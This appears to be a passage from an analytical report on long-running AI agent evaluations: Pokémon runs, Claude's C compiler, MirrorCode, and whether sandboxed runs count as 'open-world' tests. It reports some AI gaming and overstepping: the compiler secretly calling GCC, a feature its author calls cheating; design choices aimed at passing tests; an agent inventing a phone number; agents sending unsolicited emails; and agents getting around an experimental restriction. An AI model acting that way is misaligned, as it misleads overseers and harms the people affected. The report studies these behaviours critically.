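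The most serious difference may be that the models already know the game. Engadget reported that Claude knew the gym leaders' names and the order in which a player must beat them. Hu had Fable 5 play a Chinese translation of FireRed through a scaffold that gave it only screenshots and its own notes, and instructed it not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon. It won the first badge after 1,785 turns. Hu's logs show that at turn 78 it wrote in its notes that it would have to fetch "Oak's Parcel". The game did not introduce that item for another 141 turns, so the name can't have come from the screen.

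Hu then tried the same model and scaffold on Pokémon Crystal, which has a different map. Fable 5 started the game three times over 763 turns and never got across the first route. Hu concludes that its fluency in FireRed came more from detailed memory than from vision. That is plausible, but Hu ran only one short trial on each game, so the awkward layout of one route could also explain the difference. A language model can finish Crystal with the help of a map, as GPT-5.1 did.

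ARC-AGI-3 avoids this problem by rating how efficiently agents learn the rules of games they have never played. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Opus 5 scored 30.2% and the next-best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol easily reached the first badge in Pokémon Blue. The two tests differ in more than familiarity, but success in a famous game is a poor guide to how quickly a model can learn an unfamiliar one.

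### Does being stuck in a game predict being stuck at work?

Anthropic expected the abilities it saw in Pokémon to matter "far beyond playing games". Opus 4.5 is some evidence against the converse, that a model which walks in circles for days in the game will get similarly stuck in office work. One commenter on *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*, who was using the model as a programmer while it was getting lost in the game, reported that it could write a thousand lines of good code in a day. However, the commenter was also reading its notes and making small corrections. In the game, Claude spent hours searching for a lift it did not recognise, when one sentence from a colleague would have ended the search.

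Whether the failure carries over probably depends on its cause. Trouble with pixel art should matter little to an agent that works in text, but more to one that has to click through websites. Kapoor and colleagues' survey includes an estimate that agents could handle tasks 40 to 100 times longer in text than through a visual interface. Poor record-keeping seems more likely to carry over to both kinds of agent. The agent in Kapoor and colleagues' App Store run lost track of credentials it had been given, which resembles Claude's lost notes on Mt. Moon, although the model and scaffold were different.

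Karten and colleagues come closest to a statistical test. They compared models' skill at Pokémon battles with their scores on 49 standard benchmarks and found almost no relationship. They take this as a sign that battling measures something the benchmarks miss. That may be true, but the result gives no reason to think that whatever battling measures is useful at work. Battling is also a different task from exploring the map, so the finding doesn't settle the question for runs like Claude's.

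Better evidence would come from running many models several times each, on one scaffold, in both a game and a set of long work tasks. A simple correlation between the two would not be enough, because newer models tend to improve at everything. Researchers would need to allow for general ability. If *G* is progress in the game, *W* is success at work and *A* is general ability, the partial correlation is

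*r*(*GW*·*A*) = (*r*(*GW*) − *r*(*GA*)*r*(*WA*)) / √((1 − *r*(*GA*)²)(1 − *r*(*WA*)²))

Suppose game progress and work success each have a correlation of 0.8 with general ability. Even a correlation as high as 0.64 between them would then fall to zero after controlling for general ability, so the game would add nothing to what the general score already predicts. Karten and colleagues ran five models on their common scaffold, which is far too few to estimate this partial correlation well.

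Researchers could test this more directly by using the logs to count how many times an agent repeats a failed action before it tries something else, then checking whether the agents that persist longest in the game also persist longest at work. They could also change one part of the scaffold and see whether performance changes on both kinds of task. Anthropic has done the game half of this with Slay the Spire, a card game, where access to a file-based memory improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. If the same memory produced the same pattern on a week of office work, that would be good evidence that the game and the job depend on a common ability.

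## Software-building runs: the C compiler written by Claude

Writing a compiler is closer to paid work than finishing Pokémon Red, and it produces a program that other people can run. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had given this task to each new model in the Claude 4 series. The first Opus 4 models barely produced a working compiler. Opus 4.5 wrote one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. In early 2026, Carlini tried again with Opus 4.6.

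### How the agents worked

Carlini asked for a C compiler written from scratch in Rust. It had to be compatible with GCC, the standard free C compiler, and able to compile the Linux kernel. He specified parts of the design, such as the kind of internal representation the compiler should use to optimise programs, but left the details to Claude.

Each of the 16 agents had its own container and its own copy of the code, and sent finished changes to a shared repository. To claim a task, an agent added a small text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software blocked the second claim and that agent had to pick something else. Every session began in a fresh container with no memory of previous ones, so the agent had to learn the state of the project from notes left by earlier sessions. No agent was in charge. Most took whatever problem seemed most obvious,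 though Carlini gave a few of them standing jobs, such as merging duplicate code or criticising the design as a Rust developer would.

The agents could use only Rust's standard library and had no internet access, so they couldn't download another compiler's source code, install a package that did part of the job, or ask a stranger for help. But they could still use what Claude had learned in training. Carlini calls the result a "clean-room implementation", though that term usually means the programmers never saw the original code. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) writes that the code of GCC and of LLVM, another major compiler project, was clearly in the training data, and that Claude effectively translated large parts of both into Rust. Lattner, who built the Clang compiler, doesn't object to this, since he learned from GCC himself. But Claude's prior knowledge makes the task less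 of a test of invention, much as knowing the gym leaders' names made Pokémon less of a test of exploration.

### Tests and the reference compiler

Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests. He writes that they had to be nearly perfect because Claude would otherwise solve the wrong problem. He collected existing compiler test suites, wrote scripts that built open-source programs, and added new tests when he noticed Claude making a particular kind of mistake.

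Carlini also adapted the tests to a language model's weaknesses. The tests printed only a few lines, to avoid filling the model's limited working memory, and saved the rest to a file it could search. Claude can't tell the time and would spend hours running tests, so he added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent got the same sample every time, so it could see whether it had broken something. The samples differed between agents, so together they still covered all the tests.

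Running agents in parallel worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could fix a different one. After the pass rate reached 99%, each agent took a different open-source program to compile, such as the database SQLite. Compiling the Linux kernel was harder because it was effectively one enormous test. All the agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, so 16 agents were no better than one.

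Carlini solved this with a new test program that used GCC as a reference. It compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug wasn't in the files Claude's compiler had handled. If it failed, the program could compile some of those files with GCC instead and try again. With only one faulty file among about 2,800, halving the remaining candidates each time would find it in 12 attempts, since 2¹² = 4,096. Agents could now look for different bugs in different files. Some faults appeared only when Claude's compiler had compiled both files in a particular pair, and finding those pairs took a further search.

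Near the end, Claude often broke existing features when it added new ones. Carlini responded with continuous integration, which tests each change automatically, and stricter rules to stop new changes from breaking old code.

The project's README, *CCC*, states that a human guided some of the process by writing tests but never worked interactively with Claude on debugging. That fits Carlini's account, but his help during the run still mattered. His comparison with GCC split a job that the agents couldn't divide among themselves into many smaller ones. Dividing up work and protecting old features are normal parts of running a software project, unlike incidental obstacles such as a CAPTCHA. The same issue came up when Joel Zhang improved Gemini's scaffold partway through its Pokémon game. Carlini's run is good evidence of what Claude can build when an expert designs its working conditions, but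 weaker evidence that Claude could have organised the project alone.

### What they produced

The run took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions. Claude read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, at a cost of just under $20,000, or about $10 a session. The finished compiler had 100,000 lines of code. Carlini reports that it could build a bootable version of Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors, and that it compiled PostgreSQL, Redis, FFmpeg and the game Doom. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture tests", a collection of programs chosen to expose compiler bugs.

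Carlini also reports that even with all its optimisations on, the compiler produced less efficient programs than GCC with all optimisations off. Its assembler, which turns the compiler's output into machine code, and its linker, which joins the pieces into one program, were still buggy, so he used GCC's for his demonstration. According to the README, however, the compiler needs no outside tools. The two statements may refer to different versions, since Carlini planned to let Claude keep working on the code after the announcement.

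The compiler also needed GCC to start Linux on x86 processors, which begin in an old 16-bit mode. Linux allows 32 kilobytes of code for this stage, but Claude's compiler produced over 60, so Claude had the compiler call GCC instead. Carlini describes this as cheating. The ARM and RISC-V versions did not have this problem.

Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults but only partly succeeded, because new features and bug fixes frequently broke things that already worked. He concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities, but he gave no limit in lines of code. Kapoor and colleagues put it at around 100,000 lines, which is only the program's size when progress slowed. It is impossible to tell from one run whether the trouble came from the program's size, the difficulty of the remaining features or poor decisions early on.

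### What outsiders found

Anthropic published the compiler's source code and full history. Within hours, according to *CCC vs GCC* (2026), someone opened the first issue in its bug tracker, titled "Hello world does not compile". Hello world, a short program that prints a greeting, is traditionally the first exercise in programming. The example in the project's README failed on fresh installations of Fedora and Ubuntu, two popular versions of Linux. The compiler had not searched the right folders for two standard files of definitions, which a C compiler normally supplies itself. The issue received 288 thumbs-up reactions and over 200 comments. Some commenters asked Claude to fix the bug, and others joked that their jobs were safe.

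The compiler could handle the Linux kernel but not hello world because the kernel contains its own versions of the missing files. Ordinary programs such as SQLite need the standard ones, so the compiler presumably found them on Carlini's machines but not on other people's. A few days later, *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC* (2026) described a test on a Google cloud machine in which similar small programs compiled without trouble. Either that machine kept the files where the compiler looked for them, or someone had fixed the bug by then.

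In that second test, most of the small programs behaved identically under both compilers. In a test of decimal arithmetic, every digit matched. But Claude's compiler produced less efficient machine code. It kept moving values to memory and back when it could have left them in the processor's registers, which are small, very fast storage slots. It also left the finished program with a message from code that could never run, while GCC removed that message.

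*CCC vs GCC* tested Claude's compiler on a larger program, the Linux kernel. The compiler processed all 2,844 C files in the author's kernel configuration without an error, but the linker then reported about 40,784 errors and produced no kernel. The author traced the linker errors to faulty entries that the compiler had written for the linker. This result conflicts with Carlini's report of a bootable kernel, unless the two builds used different compiler versions or kernel settings.

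The same author built SQLite with both compilers and ran a set of database operations. Both versions gave the same answers. GCC's version took 10.3 seconds without optimisation, and Claude's took over two hours, 737 times as long. But a single query accounted for about 98% of that time. Without it, Claude's version would have taken roughly 15 times as long as GCC's, which is still bad but much closer to what Carlini's description suggests.

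*CCC vs GCC* doesn't correctly explain why the query ran 158,129 times slower. It estimates that poor use of registers made each step about four times slower, that the larger program added another factor of two or three, and that these slowdowns compounded over a billion steps. But a fixed slowdown per step doesn't compound, so together these factors would make the query at most about 12 times slower. GCC's version finished in 0.047 seconds, far too fast for a billion steps, so the two versions probably carried out the query in different ways. If so, Claude's compiler had changed how SQLite worked, and a check that compared only the answers would have missed it.

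### Why readers disagreed

*Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC* reports that some people saw the compiler as a great feat by autonomous agents, while others replied that C compilers are a solved problem, that GitHub is full of examples to learn from, and that this compiler still relied on GCC's tools. Willison (2026), who blogs about AI, was closer to the first view and called Carlini's post the most convincing story so far about the new model's capabilities.

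Much of the disagreement came from different standards. As Kapoor and colleagues point out, the compiler was impressive compared with what earlier agents could do but disappointing compared with a professional product. Carlini had partly made his standard clear by calling the project a capability benchmark and writing that the compiler was not yet a drop-in replacement for a real one, so complaints about slow output confirmed what he had already said. The README's broken example was different, because it was a claim about the product that any reader could check.

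In his review, Lattner calls the compiler "real progress" and compares it to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. But he finds nothing new in it and thinks several of its design choices were aimed at passing tests, so he doubts that it will work well much beyond its test suite. This objection is more serious than slowness because it affects what the 99% score means. The agents had spent two weeks working against those tests, so the score shows that they could satisfy a demanding set of checks, but it is less informative about programs outside the tests.

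Lattner also notes that compilers suit AI agents unusually well. Their parts are clearly separated, the field has decades of written knowledge, and tests give a clear pass or fail. Success at building a compiler should therefore carry over best to other software with good automatic checks.

### A sandboxed process and a released product

The agents worked in a sandbox, but people who had no part in designing the tests later ran the compiler on machines that Carlini hadn't chosen. A sandboxed run can therefore provide evidence from the open world after it ends, if it produces something that others can use. Claude's Pokémon run had a large public audience but produced nothing comparable for viewers to test.

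The evidence from after the release is mainly about the compiler. The hello world failure showed that the compiler depended on how a machine was set up. It showed little about how the agents would have dealt with an annoyed user or a vague bug report, because responding to complaints was not part of their task. If Carlini had made the agents responsible for the bug tracker and published what they did, the project would also have been a live evaluation of the agents.

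Carlini could have found these faults without releasing the compiler. Both outside testers used virtual or cloud machines and chose their own programs to compile, and he could have done the same. Installing the compiler on a second, clean machine would probably have exposed the missing files. The release added people with no stake in the result and a variety of machines. Coverage was uneven, since volunteers test what interests them, and a less famous compiler might have received no outside tests.

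### Cursor's browser, vinext and MirrorCode

Other groups have had agents write large programs with more or less guidance from existing tests, and with different people checking the result.

| Project | What guided the agents | Who checked the result |
|---|---|---|
| C compiler | Existing test suites, and GCC as a reference | Carlini, then outside programmers |
| Cursor's browser | No test suite mentioned by Kapoor and colleagues | Cursor, then people who tried to build it |
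| vinext | Test suites for the software it was copying and building on | Cloudflare, then online commenters |
| MirrorCode | The original program, its documentation and some of the tests | An automatic scorer, using hidden tests as well |

In January 2026, Wilson Lin ran Cursor's browser project with GPT-5.2 agents, which wrote over a million lines of Rust. That is ten times as much as Carlini's agents wrote, which is another reason to doubt that 100,000 lines is a general ceiling. But length is a poor measure of success. The browser could display simple websites but was far from ready for ordinary use, and one outsider reported that it failed to build, with 32 errors. Coordination was a problem here too. Kapoor and colleagues report that when the agents worked as equals, only two or three were effective, until Cursor reorganised them into a hierarchy.

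vinext had much more to build on. An engineer at the internet company Cloudflare worked with Claude for about a week, at a cost of roughly $1,100, to reproduce the web framework Next.js on top of Vite, an existing tool for building websites. He reported that vinext covered 94% of Next.js's programming interface. Commenters on the forum Hacker News then found security limitations, and pointed out that existing tests and Vite itself had done much of the hard work. The low price therefore says little about what it would cost to build such a framework without them.

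MirrorCode turns this kind of project into a benchmark. Epoch AI and METR chose 25 programs, including file utilities, cryptography tools and interpreters for programming languages. An agent must rewrite one of them without internet access or the original source code. It can run the original any number of times to see its output, much as Carlini's agents could compare their compiler with GCC. The agent solves the task only if its program matches the original's output exactly on every test.

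Epoch AI's setup differs from Carlini's mainly in how it checks the agent's work. It hides an average of 34% of the tests from the agent, so the agent can't pass by storing a list of correct answers. Epoch AI also copies the finished code to a separate sandbox without the original program, so the code can't pass by secretly calling that program. Under this rule, the C compiler could not have built a bootable x86 kernel, because it needed GCC for the 16-bit stage. Epoch AI also explicitly told agents to cheat, and none succeeded with the current setup.

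According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology program of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests but count as failures under the benchmark's rule, so a strict pass mark can hide how close a program came to passing. Another run lasted 19 days without human help and cost $2,600.

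The models have probably seen the original programs in training, so familiarity is a concern here too. Epoch AI looked for signs of memorisation and found that agents solved some tasks that showed none and failed some that did. It concludes that memorisation doesn't explain most of the results, though it may have helped.

Kapoor and colleagues list MirrorCode among recent open-world evaluations, but it clearly fits only one of their five dimensions, the one about complexity and duration. It is better described as a benchmark of very long tasks. Epoch AI runs each task on its leaderboard three times, which gives some idea of reliability.

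### Later work

William Zhang built a smaller C compiler, mostly with a single Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent, and reports that it compiles hello world on both Windows and Linux. It handles most features of C, but it leaves more of the work to GCC than Carlini's did and produces code for only one family of processors. The project is evidence that one agent can write a useful compiler, but it does not replicate Carlini's larger run.

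Newer benchmarks test similar work on a larger scale. When MirrorCode came out in June 2026, The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reported that Opus 4.7 led with 56% and that every model failed the hardest tasks. The developers estimated that the best models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% (Import AI, 2026). Someone who worked on the benchmark, quoted in *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, said that models seemed to have partly saturated it during its development. For the current leaderboard, Epoch AI has dropped the smallest programs and allows up to 10 billion tokens per attempt, about five times what Carlini's whole project used.

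Vals AI's *Code Migration* tests whether models can rewrite working programs in another language. In late October 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 69.83%, and the next two models scored within about two points of it. Scores were lower on Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which grades solutions by standards that maintainers of open-source projects wrote and gives no credit to a solution that fails an essential requirement. The highest score was 45.5%, by Claude Opus 5.5. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the lower score fits the complaints about the C compiler, which passed nearly all its tests but fell well short of what professional programmers would accept.

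## The arguments for and against counting sandboxed runs

Few people have taken a public position on whether Claude's Pokémon game and Carlini's compiler are open-world evaluations. Kapoor and colleagues say they are, and nobody appears to have published a rebuttal. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of AI agents, comes closest to the opposite view because it uses "openness" only for the setting in which an agent acts. Other writers doubt that such runs show much, but don't discuss the label. The argument for exclusion is therefore this report's reconstruction, as is part of the argument for inclusion, because Kapoor and colleagues defend their decision in only a few sentences.

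### The argument for inclusion

1. *The overall pattern across the five dimensions decides whether an evaluation is open-world.*

Kapoor and colleagues say this outright, and they have some freedom to define a term they are proposing. But a rule based on a pattern can still have a core requirement. Psychiatrists diagnose major depression when a patient has at least five of nine symptoms, including low mood or a loss of interest or pleasure. Openness could similarly require an evaluation to be live and to fit most of the other dimensions. The compiler run would then not count as open, however long it lasted.

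A defender of the pattern rule can reply that a core requirement would still leave hard cases, because openness is a matter of degree. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied, for instance, used live services but never submitted a paper to a conference, and someone would have to decide whether that was live enough. This is a fair point about borderline cases, but the compiler run isn't one, because Carlini's agents had no contact with anyone outside the project.

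2. *The Pokémon and compiler runs fit the pattern on length, number of tasks, human role and grading.*

Nobody disputes the length of the runs or the number of tasks. The human role is less certain, because Kapoor and colleagues' text and survey table are inconsistent about it. It is also doubtful whether the grading meets their criterion, which is that the evaluation relies mainly on close analysis of the logs. One of the main results for the compiler, the 99% pass rate, was measured automatically, and outsiders mostly examined the finished program rather than the logs of how the agents wrote it.

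The best reply is that Kapoor and colleagues apply all their criteria loosely, so they aren't making an exception for sandboxes. Their survey also includes the design tool that Codex built in 25 hours, although they note that the write-up doesn't substantively analyse what the product can and can't do. A pattern rule allows a gap like this, but several gaps together weaken the case for counting a run. A run with no live contact, a disputed human role and only partial log analysis clearly fits just two dimensions, and one long benchmark task would fit the same two.

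3. *The aims of open-world evaluations depend on these features more than on live contact.*

Kapoor and colleagues want such evaluations to find the upper bound of what agents can do, reveal failures that scores don't show, and give early warning of new abilities. The premise is most convincing for upper bounds, because finding one doesn't require members of the public. Evaluators need a large budget and someone to clear away irrelevant obstacles. They don't need many runs, because only measuring average performance requires large samples.

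Close reading of the logs can also reveal failures when no outsider is involved. One of the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credits unspent, even though their papers had not met their own standard. The researchers learned this from the logs, and a rejection from a real conference would not have shown it. More generally, *Transect* points out that without the full record of a run, it can be hard to tell whether a test measured the intended ability or a quirk of the set-up.

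However, some failures appear only when an agent deals with other people or their systems. The App Store agent invented a phone number when Apple's form asked for one. Agents in AI Village tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails, and staff at the *Wall Street Journal* manipulated the Project Vend agent into giving away stock. An evaluator could test for the first of these failures in a sandbox by building a fake form that asks for a phone number, but only if they thought of doing so beforehand.

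The value of an early warning depends on who needs it. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about their result four weeks before publishing it, because spammers might soon use agents to submit many apps. If the agent had only written the app offline, they would have had much less to tell Apple. The compiler run is a different warning, more useful to employers of programmers than to anyone who runs a review process.

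A live run may not produce the relevant evidence either. In the App Store run, Apple's reviewers raised no substantive objections, so Kapoor and colleagues never saw how the agent would handle a rejection. The premise therefore holds for upper bounds and many hidden failures, but not for warnings about particular institutions, which the run was meant to provide.

4. *Success in a sandbox shows that the ability exists.*

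Kapoor and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain why they told the App Store agent that it was in a test. They argue that an agent that completes a task has shown it can do so, whether or not it knew about the test. *Thoughts on causal isolation of AI evaluation benchmarks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that when a test is very close to the real task, a working solution should also work outside the test. The compiler partly supports this, since it later compiled programs on strangers' machines, though sometimes with trouble.

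Sandboxed runs can show that an agent has an ability, but so can benchmarks. An agent shows an ability when it fixes a bug in SWE-bench Verified, and nobody concludes that SWE-bench Verified is an open-world evaluation. Showing an ability is a reason to take sandboxed runs seriously, but not to call them open-world evaluations.

It can also be hard to tell which ability a success shows. Claude already knew about Pokémon, for example, so its success in the game may partly reflect that knowledge. The LessWrong commenter zchuang suspects that this problem is worse for Pokémon than for chess games played by language models, because players have posted so many Pokémon guides online.

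A defender can accept all this and claim only that a particular agent did a particular task once under stated conditions. Evaluators can then test whether sandbox results carry over to other settings. *CivWorldBench* (2026), for example, measures how well language models forecast events in simulated worlds and reports that these scores correlate with the models' scores on real-world forecasting. That is useful evidence about the benchmark, but a correlation across models can't show whether any single run would have succeeded outside the sandbox.

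### The argument for exclusion

1. *An open-world evaluation should take place in the open world.*

This is how most people would understand the words, and Kapoor and colleagues encourage that reading. They write in their essay's summary that "Researchers have started testing AI in such real-world settings" and then introduce "open-world evaluations" as the name for these tests. Zhu and Cai give a reason to use the word strictly. They classify a setting by the effects of an agent's actions, however rich or varied the setting looks. A computer-generated landscape can look endless while running in a simulator that someone can reset, whereas one short command to a bank's software can affect real customers.

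The objection is that "open world" already has other meanings. In video games, it means a large map that the player can explore freely, and every such world is a simulation. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) uses it for conditions that differ from those in training, so an agent can face an open world without interacting with real users. That study trained a small model on 6,050 examples and tested it on 880 others in a synthetic sandbox, which let the researchers introduce the differences one at a time.

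Kapoor and colleagues can't easily use this defence, because they define openness as live deployment rather than a sandbox. To adopt a broader definition, they would have to rewrite the first of their five dimensions.

2. *The claimed gain in validity comes from live contact.*

Kapoor and colleagues attribute much of the trouble with benchmarks to the gap between sandboxes and the real world. A footnote to their essay says that sandboxed benchmarks stop agents from looking up answers "at the cost of construct validity", since an agent doing the same task in the real world could use the internet. Carlini's agents couldn't use it either, so by this reasoning his run also lost construct validity. According to the paper's appendix, as realistic sandboxes become harder to build, the real setting may become cheaper to use as well as more valid. The appendix cites the move from simulated shops to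 Project Vend.

*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) also recommends a focus on real-world applicability, drawing on how other fields test bridges, medicines and food. But this recommendation is about evaluation in general, so it doesn't settle whether sandboxed runs should count.

A defender of inclusion can reply that Kapoor and colleagues also expect greater validity from other features, all of which a sandboxed run can have. Developers can't easily train a model for a task that is hard to specify. Human help keeps a crashed server from counting against the agent, and close reading exposes shortcuts.

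Close reading can only do so much, though. *Measurement Without Validity* proposes that the validity of an evaluation is at most the product of the validity of its parts:

*V* ≤ *V*₁ × *V*₂ × *V*₃

Here *V*₁ is for the tasks, *V*₂ for the simulated people and *V*₃ for the judging. If the three stages keep 70%, 80% and 75% of the valid signal, the whole evaluation keeps at most 42%. With a perfect judge, the limit rises only to 56% (0.7 × 0.8). Experts may agree completely about a log that records a distorted situation.

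The formula is a rough guide and assumes that the losses are independent. It is also less of a problem for the compiler than for a simulated shop, because no program played a person in Carlini's sandbox and *V*₂ would not lower the total. The premise is therefore strongest for tasks that involve other people and fairly weak for tasks that a programmer could do alone.

Testing in a real setting also creates validity problems. *Evaluating Frontier-Model Agent Skills with Open-Weight Models in a Science Gateway* (2026) describes tests of agents inside the research platform where they are deployed. One step failed in all 33 baseline trials that reached it because the machine hosting the evaluation lacked a feature the software needed. Someone who saw only the scores could have blamed the models. Agents also got around one of the experiment's restrictions while working on their tasks, which changed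 the conditions the researchers were trying to hold fixed.

A sandbox gives better evidence for some questions because an offline agent can't look up the answer. Carlini's run was offline, so it is better evidence that Claude could write a compiler without outside help than the same run with a web browser would have been.

A supporter of exclusion can answer that evaluators don't need a sandbox to keep agents from looking up answers. Kirgis and colleagues let their agents search the web but tested them on unpublished papers, so the answers weren't online. Using unpublished papers also addressed the risk that a model may remember an answer from its training data, which an offline sandbox doesn't remove. But the method is hard to scale because it requires researchers who will share unpublished work and spend days grading the results. Kirgis and colleagues managed only two papers. For a familiar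 task such as writing a compiler, cutting off network access is much simpler.

3. *Without live contact, the class shrinks to long benchmark tasks that someone has read closely.*

If sandboxed runs count, open-world evaluations differ from agent benchmarks with log analysis mainly in length, the number of tasks and the possibility of human help. The essay mentions one other difference, that in an open-world evaluation "success can't be neatly specified or automatically graded". Neither disputed run clearly meets this condition, because a program can check whether a player has finished Pokémon Red or whether a compiled kernel starts.

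The reply is that these checks can't show much of what people wanted to know, such as whether the compiler's code was well designed. Lattner could judge that only by reading the code. A two-week run also needs different methods from a benchmark task that takes an hour. Anyone planning a long sandboxed run would learn more from Kapoor and colleagues' recommendations than from a guide to building benchmarks.

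This is a good reason to study sandboxed and live runs together, but the group could be called something like "long-run case studies", with "open-world" reserved for the live runs. Kapoor and colleagues would lose very little, because their advice about documenting help, releasing logs and reporting costs applies equally to both.

4. *Readers will take the label as evidence that an agent can cope with live deployment.*

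People often draw broader conclusions about AI than the tests support. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* quotes a group of AI scholars who complain that companies test their systems on narrow tasks and then make sweeping claims about their abilities. One commenter on Kapoor and colleagues' essay called open-world evaluations the "trust but verify" badge they wanted for every capability claim, which is a small sign of how readers take the label. A reader who sees the label as a badge may not check whether the run was live.

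One comment is very little evidence, and nobody seems to have measured how readers interpret the term. Kapoor and colleagues also openly describe the two runs as sandboxed, and they advise evaluators to state what they are measuring and what a success would show. Readers of an evaluation that follows this advice shouldn't be misled.

But people often repeat a label without its caveats. Researchers could test how much this matters by giving two groups the same account of the compiler run, calling it an open-world evaluation for one group and a sandboxed case study for the other. They would then ask both groups how likely the agent is to handle a dispute with a customer. If the answers were the same, this premise would be much weaker.

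The case against giving sandboxed runs the same name as live ones is stronger. It relies mainly on Kapoor and colleagues' own definition of openness and their account of why live settings matter. The arguments for inclusion mostly support studying both kinds of run with the same methods, which doesn't require a shared name.

### Controlled and live tests answer different questions

In *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) take a third position. They argue that an evaluator should first decide which question to answer, and then choose conditions that suit it. They are a different team from the one that wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, and they aren't replying to the paper on open-world evaluations.

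Two models might score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark. If both ran on the same scaffold, under the same conditions, the difference is evidence about the models. If each team built its own scaffold, the scores compare two complete systems, and the better scaffold may explain the gap. An evaluator can also keep one model or system fixed and deliberately change its conditions to test how robust its performance is. A reader can't tell from the scores alone which of these comparisons the evaluator made.

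Zhu, Sun and colleagues compare tests with a fixed scaffold and environment to a wind tunnel. Engineers compare two wing shapes by mounting them the same way in the same flow of air. They can then measure the difference between the wings, but the result doesn't guarantee how either would behave in conditions they didn't test. Likewise, researchers can compare models using a fixed scaffold and environment, and the result applies to that scaffold and environment.

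Their motorsport analogy contrasts testing a part with testing the whole. Engineers can test a racing engine on a bench, where they control the load. A Formula 1 lap time also depends on the rest of the car, the driver, the tyres and the strategy. Both measurements are valid, but a faster lap doesn't prove that the engine is better.

Whether an evaluator tests a model or a complete system is a separate choice from whether to use a sandbox. The motorsport analogy doesn't quite equate the wind tunnel and test bench with sandboxed evaluations and the race with a live one, because a racing team can also drive a complete car around an empty track. The compiler run was more like that track test, since it tested a whole system, including Claude, Carlini's loop and his test programs, in a closed setting. The App Store run also tested a whole system, but in a live setting.

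Zhu, Sun and colleagues also respond to the objection that sandboxes lack ecological validity, meaning that they are too unlike the settings where people will use the agents. They accept that a sandbox may leave out things that happen in deployment, but argue that a fair comparison of models requires only matching conditions. Agents may still take different paths through the task. They cite WebArena, which runs its own copies of websites, as both realistic and repeatable. They would allow live conditions for comparing complete systems, if every system has the same kinds of task, access, grading and budget.

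This answer is sound but incomplete. WebArena shows that a sandbox can reproduce web pages well, but not that it can reproduce a suspicious customer or a reviewer who can say no. Zhu, Sun and colleagues don't claim that it can. They conclude that controlled and live tests provide "complementary evidence rather than substitutes for one another". Kirgis and colleagues similarly see automatically scored tasks, blind peer review and their own expert-graded runs as measuring different aspects of research ability.

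The third kind of test, for robustness, can measure what a sandbox leaves out. BrowseComp asks agents to find information on the live web, while BrowseComp-Plus gives them a fixed collection of documents. An evaluator could run one agent on the live web, on a fixed copy, and on copies from several dates, and report the range of its scores. If the scores barely changed, the fixed copy would be a good substitute for the live web on that type of task. Carlini could similarly repeat his run with internet access, although he could hardly afford enough attempts to separate the effect of the internet from luck.

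Zhu, Sun and colleagues' scheme is mainly about what a comparison of scores can show. Neither the compiler run nor the App Store run compared two agents under matched conditions, so the scheme doesn't decide whether the compiler run is an open-world evaluation. Zhu, Sun and colleagues also leave aside whether the task measures the right ability. Zhu and Cai's approach is easier to apply to a single run. They describe separately how much authority an agent has, how long its goals and memory last, and how directly its actions affect the world. On these terms, the compiler run was long but had little effect on anything outside it, and its length doesn't make up for that. Kapoor and colleagues' pattern rule combines such features into one verdict, so a reader who knows only the verdict can't tell which features a run had.

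### When the label matters

As OpenAI points out in its guidance on outside evaluations, an agent's performance depends on its environment and scaffold as well as the model. A reader who knows these conditions usually learns nothing more from the label "open-world". The label does matter for claims about open-world evaluations as a group. Kapoor and colleagues, for instance, conclude from their survey that agents with a good scaffold stay on track over long coding tasks. Most of the coding projects behind that conclusion did not depend on live users, so a stricter definition of "open-world" would remove much of the evidence for it, even though the projects would be the same.

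| Claim | Does the label matter? | What a reader needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| An agent can write a working C compiler | No | The scaffold, tests, internet access and human help |
| Agents can do this reliably | No | The number of attempts, including failures |
| One model is better at it than another | No | Whether both had the same scaffold, budget and environment, and how much repeated runs varied |
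| An agent can get an app through a company's review | No | Whether real reviewers took part and whether they raised objections |
| Open-world evaluations are more valid than benchmarks | Yes | Which runs count as open-world, and how many of them were live |

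## Human intervention and qualitative grading

Kapoor and colleagues cite human intervention and qualitative grading as reasons for counting the Pokémon and compiler runs as open-world. Both can improve the evidence from a sandboxed run, but human help can also inflate the result, and experts can disagree about how good the work is.

### Kinds of help

Kapoor and colleagues allow help with incidental obstacles and ask evaluators to record when, why and how they helped. People often help in other ways too, and the kind of help affects what a success shows.

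| Kind of help | Example | What a success is then evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing an incidental obstacle | Fixing a scaffold bug that crashes the session | What the agent can do under good conditions |
| Adding time or money | Extending a deadline by a day | What it can do with a larger budget |
| Urging the agent on | Telling it not to quit | What it can do if someone keeps it going |
| Enforcing the rules | Pointing out that a solution breaks the instructions | What it can do under supervision |
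| Contributing to the work | Suggesting a better design | What the person and the agent can do together |

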